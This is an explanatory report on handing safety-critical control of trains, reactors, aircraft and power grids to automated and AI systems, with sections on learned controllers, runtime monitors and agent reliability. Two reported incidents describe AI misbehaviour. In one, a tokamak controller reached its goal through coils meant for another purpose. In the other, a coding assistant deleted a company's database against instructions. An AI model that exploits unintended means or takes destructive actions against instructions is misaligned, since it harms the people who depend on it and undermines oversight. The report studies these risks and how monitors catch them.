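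Congress did not require positive train control until 2008, soon after a commuter train ran through a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and 25 people died. James Hall, a former chairman of the NTSB, called this a "tombstone mentality", Trains (2021) reports. Congress extended the original deadline of December 2015 to 2018, and to 2020 for some railways, according to Transportation Today's *NTSB urges railroads to quickly complete positive train control implementation*. The railways met the final deadline.

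From 1969 to 2019, the NTSB (2021) investigated 154 rail accidents that it thought positive train control could have prevented. They killed 305 people, or about six a year, and injured 6,883. Sumwalt (2018) counted 22 such accidents and 29 deaths between the 2008 law requiring the system and September 2018.

Not all of these deaths resulted from delay. Railways could not have installed a reliable system across the country in 1970, and many of the 29 people died before the first deadline. In May 2015, for example, eight people died in Philadelphia when a train took a curve at more than twice the speed limit, seven months before the railway's deadline to install the system. If preventable accidents continued to kill about three people a year, the five-year extension led to about 15 deaths.

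In 2010, the federal railway regulator estimated that positive train control would cost railways roughly 20 times as much as the accidents it would prevent. Hundreds of Americans die at level crossings every year, so the same money might have saved more people there. The deaths that positive train control could have prevented are a strong argument for installing it, but they don't settle how quickly railways should have done so.

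Railways, at least, had little reason to wait for the kind of proof that EASA wanted. Positive train control adds a check while leaving the driver with almost all of the control, and it usually responds to trouble by stopping the train. It could still fail, and drivers might come to rely on it too much, but replacing drivers would lose far more of the cases in which they prevent an accident.

### Comparing the decisions

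| Decision | Evidence beforehand | Independent fallback | Staged introduction | Incident reporting | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART opens, 1972 | Tests that its own engineers disputed | Weak until BART added a second check on train detection | Line by line | Poor: BART dismissed engineers who raised concerns | Fairly easy: run fewer trains |
| Metro ends automatic driving, 2009 | Cause still unknown | Weak: operators relied on the same track circuits | None | Improved after the collision | Easy in principle, but took 15 years |
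| Metro restores automatic driving, 2024–25 | Safety certification, then overrun counts | Operator, with the same train detection | Line by line | Good for overruns, with some late reports | Easy: operators can drive |
| Airliners with two pilots, 1981 | Years of service on smaller jets | Second pilot | One aircraft type at a time | Strong | Hard: no seat for an engineer |
| Airliners with one pilot, undecided | Too weak for EASA | A resting pilot, or automation | Cruise first, if approved | Strong | Easy while a second pilot is on board |
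| Sizewell B, 1995 | Extensive analysis and testing | Strong: separate system without computers | Little: the whole system had to work from the start | Strong | Hard |
| Positive train control, 2008–20 | Decades of accident investigations | Driver | Line by line | Strong for serious accidents | Easy: trains can run more slowly without it |

An independent fallback is most clearly associated with good outcomes. BART and Washington's Metro each had only one means of detecting trains, and it was unreliable in both systems. Sizewell B and the two-pilot airliner each kept a second controller that could act if the first failed. Staged introduction also seems valuable, because it let Metro study overruns on one line before changing the others. But BART also opened in stages, and its accident happened during the first stage.

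The table doesn't support a similar conclusion about ease of reversal. Two of the changes that were hardest to undo, at Sizewell B and in two-pilot airliners, have gone well. Their decision-makers may have asked for more evidence because they knew the changes would be hard to reverse. Metro easily reversed its decision in 2009, but this did not remove the fault that had caused the collision.

Seven decisions is a small sample, and people remember these seven partly because of how they turned out. Suppose three of six handovers go well, three go badly, and no precaution makes any difference. If each precaution has an even chance of being present in each case, it has a 1 in 64 chance of appearing in all three successes and none of the failures. An analyst who compares 20 such precautions still has a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one that fits this pattern.

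The case for an independent fallback is stronger than the table alone shows, because investigators know how the train went undetected at Fort Totten and engineers can work out what a second check would have done. Nobody can trace the effect of good incident reporting or a gradual start this way. To test those two precautions, researchers could list every metro that introduced automatic driving in a given decade and record its precautions before looking up its accidents.

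## Controllers that learn from data

Engineers at Sizewell B could check the protection program against a written specification and ask what each line was for. Engineers have much less to check in a learned controller, because its behaviour comes from training. An algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, sometimes millions, until the controller performs well on examples or in a simulator, and none of those numbers corresponds to a rule such as "brake before the signal".

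### What training changes

In reinforcement learning, a common method for control tasks, the controller tries actions and receives a score called the reward. Training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The reward takes the place of a specification but is far shorter. A controller learning to drive a train might gain points for punctuality and lose them for hard braking and for passing red signals. It has to learn any other behaviour the designers want from those points alone.

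*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a controller that researchers trained for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold extremely hot gas in place. The controller steadied the gas partly with coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. Nobody had written a rule against this. When the researchers removed those coils from its options and retrained it, the controller steadied the gas without straining the machine.

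Learned controllers can also fail on inputs unlike their training data. Suppose a certain kind of storm hits a power grid on average once in ten years, and the data cover two years (invented figures). The chance that the data contain no such storm is about 82 per cent. A written program may also lack a rule for the storm, but a careful reader might notice the omission. A neural network, the usual kind of learned controller, normally produces an answer for any input, and a bad guess may look no different from a good answer. Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but it also has to work on inputs they didn't think to test.

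Statistical testing works as well as before because the rule of three does not depend on what is inside a program. A run of 30,000 independent successes is as much evidence about a learned controller as about a hand-written one. But engineers lose most other evidence, such as line-by-line review. Mathematical proof is still possible for small networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of neural networks that tell unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons.

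*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between rule-based and learned systems as a compromise, and the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved problem. Rule-based systems are often easier to understand and verify, while learned ones usually cope better with large problems.

Learned controllers are also harder to correct. An engineer who fixes a written program usually changes a few lines and can work out what depends on them. Retraining can change nearly every number in a network, so teaching it to stop on icy rails may alter how it stops on dry ones. Rerunning old tests can catch a clumsy change, but if the new version passes 10,000 stored cases, the upper bound on its failure rate in similar situations is about one in 3,300, which is far too weak to support a SIL 4 claim.

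Learned controllers are worth considering despite these difficulties because they can perform better than the ones people write. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares learned controllers with a conventional one on a simulated microreactor, whose power depends on the position of rotating drums. When the power readings were noisy, the learned controllers kept power closer to the target and moved the drums less than the conventional one did. Several learned controllers working together could also turn the drums independently while keeping the core balanced, which a single learned controller could not do.

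### What is in service and what is on trial

Driverless taxis are probably the most widely used learned controllers that can kill someone. Waymo's software depends heavily on machine learning, so its low rate of injury crashes is also evidence that a system built around learned parts can be safer than human drivers. The evidence applies to the whole system, including its ordinary software and remote staff.

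Nuclear power is at a much earlier stage. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a test on PUR-1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Computers in Idaho adjusted the reactor's power in real time, first through an ordinary automatic control loop. The team then added a learned controller, a reinforcement learning model, but the announcement does not specify how much of each command came from the model.

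The commands moved only an auxiliary rod, and the reactor's own safety systems could overrule them. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes what is probably the same rod, which is part of a separate test rig in the reactor pool and has only a small effect on the chain reaction. Readings leave the reactor's control system through a one-way link, and commands from outside go only to the rig. The cycle of measuring, calculating and responding has to take less than a second. In tests, encrypting and sending up to 2,000 signals took about 0.39 seconds of that.

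This is a careful way to try out a learned controller, because a bad command could have very little effect. For the same reason, the test is weak evidence about a controller in charge of the main rods. Neither the laboratory nor Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) reports how long the learned model ran or how often it made mistakes.

China's best-known proposal, "AI for ADANES", is still a plan. Researchers presented it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. ADANES is a design for a nuclear plant driven by a particle accelerator, although Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, describes it as an AI system. AI for ADANES is a road map for using AI in the plant, and the facility for testing the design is still under construction, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI road map unveiled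 to advance intelligent nuclear energy systems* (2026). The plant would be subcritical, meaning its chain reaction dies out when the accelerator stops. This would give a controller a simple way to shut it down, though the fuel would still need cooling.

The Institute of Modern Physics (2026), which is developing ADANES, wants to combine data with physical models and expert knowledge to reconcile opaque AI with strict nuclear safety requirements. This approach is sensible, but one of the road map's five layers is "continuous evolution". If that means the controller keeps changing in service, engineers will have to decide how much of its earlier record still applies.

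American nuclear power plants use AI mainly for paperwork. Staff at Diablo Canyon in California use it to search technical documents, and Zaremba reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA are introducing tools that help draft licensing applications. Errors in these documents can matter, but people have time to find them.

If AI does reach a reactor's main controls, the most dangerous moment may be the handover between it and the operators. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) assumes that AI is suitable in principle but rules out full autonomy. It uses STPA to identify ways the handover could go wrong. The AI might signal too late that an operator needs to take over, or an operator might give it control in a situation it can't handle. Handovers from ordinary automation can fail too. At Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, operators did not complete a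 switch from automatic to manual control of a rod, and the reactor's power rose too high within about 40 seconds.

Aviation regulators are still developing rules for AI. In 2024 the FAA published a road map that distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed guidance on trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. No learned controller flies an airliner carrying passengers. In a 2023 military trial, learned software flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed one, with safety pilots on board who could take over.

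| System | Role of the learned part | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo taxis | Much of the driving | Public service |
| American power reactors | Searching and drafting documents | In use, but not for control |
| PUR-1 | Small power adjustments | Demonstration |
| Modified F-16 | Mock dogfights | Demonstration with safety pilots |
| Microreactor | Turning the control drums | Simulation |
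| ADANES | Control and many other tasks | Road map |

### Runtime assurance

Engineers can use a learned controller without having to prove that it is safe. In runtime assurance, a simpler program watches the learned controller and replaces it when it comes too close to a safety limit. Auto GCAS does this for a human pilot. On a train approaching a red signal, it could work like this:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as holding the current speed.
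2. Twice a second, a monitor calculates where that action would take the train by the next check, and whether the train could still stop before the signal from there.
3. If it could, the monitor lets the action through.
4. If it couldn't, the monitor rejects the action and a backup controller applies the brakes until the train stops.

Engineers verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly, which is practical because both can be short programs. The monitor has to switch while this much track remains:

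distance = vt + v²/(2b)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes take hold and *b* is the braking rate. As an invented example, suppose the train is travelling at 120 km/h, the delay is 2.5 seconds and the brakes slow the train by one metre per second every second. The train travels 83 metres during the delay and another 556 while braking, so the monitor has to act at least 639 metres before the signal.

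This arrangement greatly reduces the testing needed. If the learned controller would run past a red signal once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup together fail once in 10,000 demands, the train will run past a red signal about once in 10 million hours. Engineers could support the figure for the monitor and backup with 30,000 realistic simulated approaches without a failure. Showing a rate of once in 10 million hours for the learned controller alone would take 30 million hours without a failure.

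The calculation covers only the hazard that the monitor measures. Suppose that once in 100,000 hours the learned controller does something dangerous unrelated to signals, such as leaving a station with a passenger caught in a door. The total risk is then about a hundred times the calculated risk, and a better signal monitor would not reduce it.

The monitor may also switch too late. If wet rails reduce the braking rate to 0.7, a train that starts this procedure at 639 metres will pass the signal at about 66 km/h. A larger safety margin would prevent this but would also stop trains more often when nothing was wrong, the same trade-off as in Auto GCAS.

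Sometimes the backup has no safe state to reach. On an airliner, it would have to fly and land the aircraft, which makes it much harder to verify. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where it cannot use GPS and may lose its signal. Its designers had to create a safe state by enabling the drone to retrace its path and land.

Farrell and colleagues also report a test on a robotic arm for collecting space debris. The researchers wrote 20 requirements for the arm and deliberately introduced faults, which the monitors detected. But some requirements that the arm had seemed to meet in simulation were a problem on real hardware. A monitor built on the same simulation might share the simulation's errors.

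An alternative that avoids a sudden switch is to leave a conventional controller running and let the learned one add corrections. *A reinforcement learning approach to augment conventional PID* (2025) applies this to nuclear plants that have to vary their output. The learned controller performed well when a signal disappeared but less well when the signal stuck at one value. In both cases, the conventional controller kept the system stable and eventually brought it back to a steady state. Engineers still need to limit the size of the corrections.

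### The reliability of language-model agents

A monitor is harder to write for a language-model agent, a program that uses a language model to choose a series of actions, such as searching a database and then changing a record. The agent's actions are too varied for anyone to easily list the dangerous ones. Developers usually report the share of tasks an agent completes, which does not show whether its failures are predictable or harmful.

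Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose 12 measures in four groups:

- consistency, or whether the agent does the same thing each time
- robustness to faults and to changes in wording
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm results

To measure consistency, they run each task several times and find the share of successes, *p*. The task's score is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents that each complete 90 per cent of their work can therefore score differently. One that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth scores 1, while one that fails one attempt in ten on every task scores 0.64. A company could give the first agent's tenth task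 to a person, but would have to check everything the second agent did.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests included 165 tasks involving web research and work with files, and 26 involving airline customer service. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved only slightly, much less than accuracy did. On the research tasks, reliability barely improved.

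The detailed results are more mixed. Recent models broke fewer rules and estimated their overall success rate more accurately. Most handled technical faults well, yet many still did worse when given a reworded instruction with the same meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of doing a task.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that they used only two sets of tasks and one way of running the agents on each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. The study is too small to measure rare failures. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 attempts, so an agent that broke no rules in the study could still break one in about 2 per cent of future attempts. Agents that behave well in tests may also not do so in use, and Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant that deleted a company's database against instructions.

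These results don't rule out agents in safety-critical work. An agent that drafts a maintenance plan for an engineer to approve can be useful at 90 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements as agents gain autonomy, which seems right, provided the engineer actually checks the plan.

### A formula for automation risk

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a way to calculate how much that checking is worth. They split the expected loss from a decision into three parts:

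expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. A company can reduce P(F) with a better model and P(H | F, A) with better checks, such as a fast way to stop the system. Srivastava and Sah argue that companies spend too much on reducing P(F) and too little on reducing P(H | F, A).

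Srivastava and Sah's main example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm. In August 2012, the firm installed new software that reactivated old code by mistake, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah assume that the firm could have lost at most $500 million and that a failure had a 0.9 chance of causing harm. Dividing 440 by 0.9 × 500 gives a P(F) of about 0.98, which they describe as a near-certain risk of failure each time the firm installed software.

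That conclusion doesn't follow. The formula gives an average loss over many installations, but $440 million is the actual loss from a single installation that went wrong. If the firm had installed software safely 99 times before, the average loss would have been $4.4 million, and the same calculation would give a P(F) of about 0.01. The answer also depends on the assumed maximum. At $450 million, P(F) would be 1.09, which is impossible.

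Srivastava and Sah also estimate that closer oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83 per cent. This estimate too depends on an assumption, that only 15 per cent of failures would have caused harm with closer oversight. They leave validation to future work, for which they want data on more than 500 incidents, the number of systems that had no incident, and records of rescues (failures that somebody caught in time), which few companies count.

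More fundamentally, the formula has no term for accidents that people cause. It assumes that P(F) stays the same at every level of automation, and the examples assume that more automation makes harm more likely. A company that used the formula to compare drivers with software would count the drivers' rescues but not their mistakes. Anyone using it to evaluate Auto GCAS would have rejected the system unless they added the pilots' errors. Separating failures from harm is still useful, because engineers can measure how often a check stops a bad command.

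### AI in nuclear warning and command

In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement does not settle how much AI may contribute to the warnings those people rely on.

The best argument for using AI is that it could compare data from many sensors faster than officers can, leaving leaders more of their few minutes to decide. It might also have recognised the false alarm that Petrov had to judge himself. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, went further, arguing that the United States should consider an automated response. They feared that new weapons would leave a president too little time to react, and that an enemy might be tempted to strike first.

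However, even an excellent warning system will mostly give false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 each year, the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and it gives a false alarm once in ten years (these figures are invented). Only about 1 per cent of alarms are then real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, the share rises to about 9 per cent, so launching automatically after an alarm would still be a mistake about ten times out of eleven. Officers might also trust the better system more, because they would rarely see it make a mistake.

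Developers have no data on real nuclear attacks with which to train an AI system, and an enemy could try to deceive it. A country with submarines that can survive a first strike can wait before responding, which weakens the case for speed. AI could reasonably help reject false alarms, particularly if it draws on sensors that the existing system doesn't use. The case for automatic launch is much weaker, because nobody can recall a missile and no realistic test could show that the system was reliable enough.

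### An AI dispatcher for a power grid

A grid operator has to keep electricity supply equal to demand from second to second. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below normal (50 hertz in Europe). Most of this work is less dangerous than running a reactor, but a large blackout can kill people who depend on medical equipment, heating or traffic lights.

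Suppose a company proposes an AI dispatcher that would take over four tasks. The failure rates in the table are invented targets, and the testing times follow from the rule of three.

| | Forecasting | Advice to operators | Routine dispatch | Emergency load-shedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable failure rate | One error a year larger than the reserve | One dangerous recommendation a year | Ten dangerous orders a year before checking | One missed emergency in 1,000, and one needless blackout in 100 years |
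| Evidence | Three years of past data | Three years of trial advice | Four months of trial orders, plus tests of the checker | 3,000 simulations, but few real emergencies |
| Safe state | Hold more reserve | Ignore the advice | Keep the last safe settings, but only for minutes | None while the frequency is falling |
| Fallback | Existing forecast | Operators' own judgement | Conventional software, then operators | Fixed relays |
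| Likely unmeasured failures | New kinds of demand | Operators who stop checking | Hazards that the checker leaves out | Emergencies unlike the simulations |

Forecasting is the easiest task to hand over. The company can test the software on old weather and demand records that it wasn't trained on, and Britain's grid operator already uses learned forecasts of solar power. One storm can cause errors for many hours in a row, so three years of data contain far fewer independent tests than hours. Old records may also not include new behaviour. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia led dozens of data centres to switch to their own backup supplies at once, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand.

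When the software only advises, operators make the decision. If it makes one dangerous recommendation a year and operators catch nine out of ten, one gets through every ten years. If they come to trust the software and catch only half, one gets through every two years. The company could measure how many they catch by planting known errors in training sessions without warning. Operators may also assume that nothing is wrong because the software hasn't alerted them. In August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio power company stopped working without anyone there noticing, which contributed to a blackout affecting about 50 million people.

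Dispatch means telling each power station how much to produce. In this example, the AI would send new orders every five minutes, and a conventional program would check them and reject any that could overload a line. If the checker misses one dangerous order in 1,000 and the AI sends ten dangerous orders a year, the result would be one serious disturbance in a century. The AI's target would therefore be at most ten dangerous orders a year, which the company could test in about four months, though the test would have to include winter and summer. Engineers would also test the checker on 3,000 dangerous orders.

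There is a good case for this handover if people do worse. Suppose operators' dispatch errors now cause five serious disturbances a century, and the AI and checker would prevent four of them. The change would be worthwhile if failures that the checker can't detect caused fewer than four. False data could cause some of these failures, because a checker that reads the same false data as the AI would approve the wrong orders. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reports a warning from Lyu Tingyan, an executive at the power company China Three Gorges, that attacks or false data could have severe consequences as machines make more of the decisions.

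Emergency load-shedding cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid. If a grid suddenly loses a fraction *d* of its supply, its frequency *f* initially falls at a rate of

fd/(2H)

where *H* measures the energy stored in its spinning machines, in seconds. With *f* = 50, *d* = 0.05 and *H* = 4 (invented values), the frequency falls by about 0.31 hertz every second. It would reach 48.8 hertz, where British relays start to cut off customers, in less than four seconds unless reserves responded. Nobody could make that decision by hand in time, so the AI would be replacing a simple automatic relay.

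The relay disconnects whole areas, including some whose rooftop solar panels are supplying power to the grid, which makes the shortage worse. An AI could make better choices about what to disconnect, but it would be hard to test. Showing that it causes no more than one needless blackout in 100 years would take 300 years of operation without one. Tests in simulation might cover the wrong emergency. In the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the main problem was high voltage. Automatically cutting off customers tends to raise the voltage further, and it did not stop the collapse.

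The company could divide this task too. Every few minutes, the AI would choose which areas to disconnect in an emergency, avoiding hospitals and areas with plenty of solar power. A checker would confirm that the list was long enough, and the relay would still control when the areas were disconnected. An AI error might then cut off the wrong town, but it couldn't trigger a blackout or prevent the relay from responding.

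On these figures, the company could hand over forecasting to AI first and routine dispatch after a trial, and keep the relays for emergencies. AI advice would let through one dangerous action every ten years, compared with one every 100 years for automatic dispatch, even though advice looks like the most cautious use of AI. Automatic dispatch does better because its actions go through the checker, so the company should run the AI's advice through it as well.
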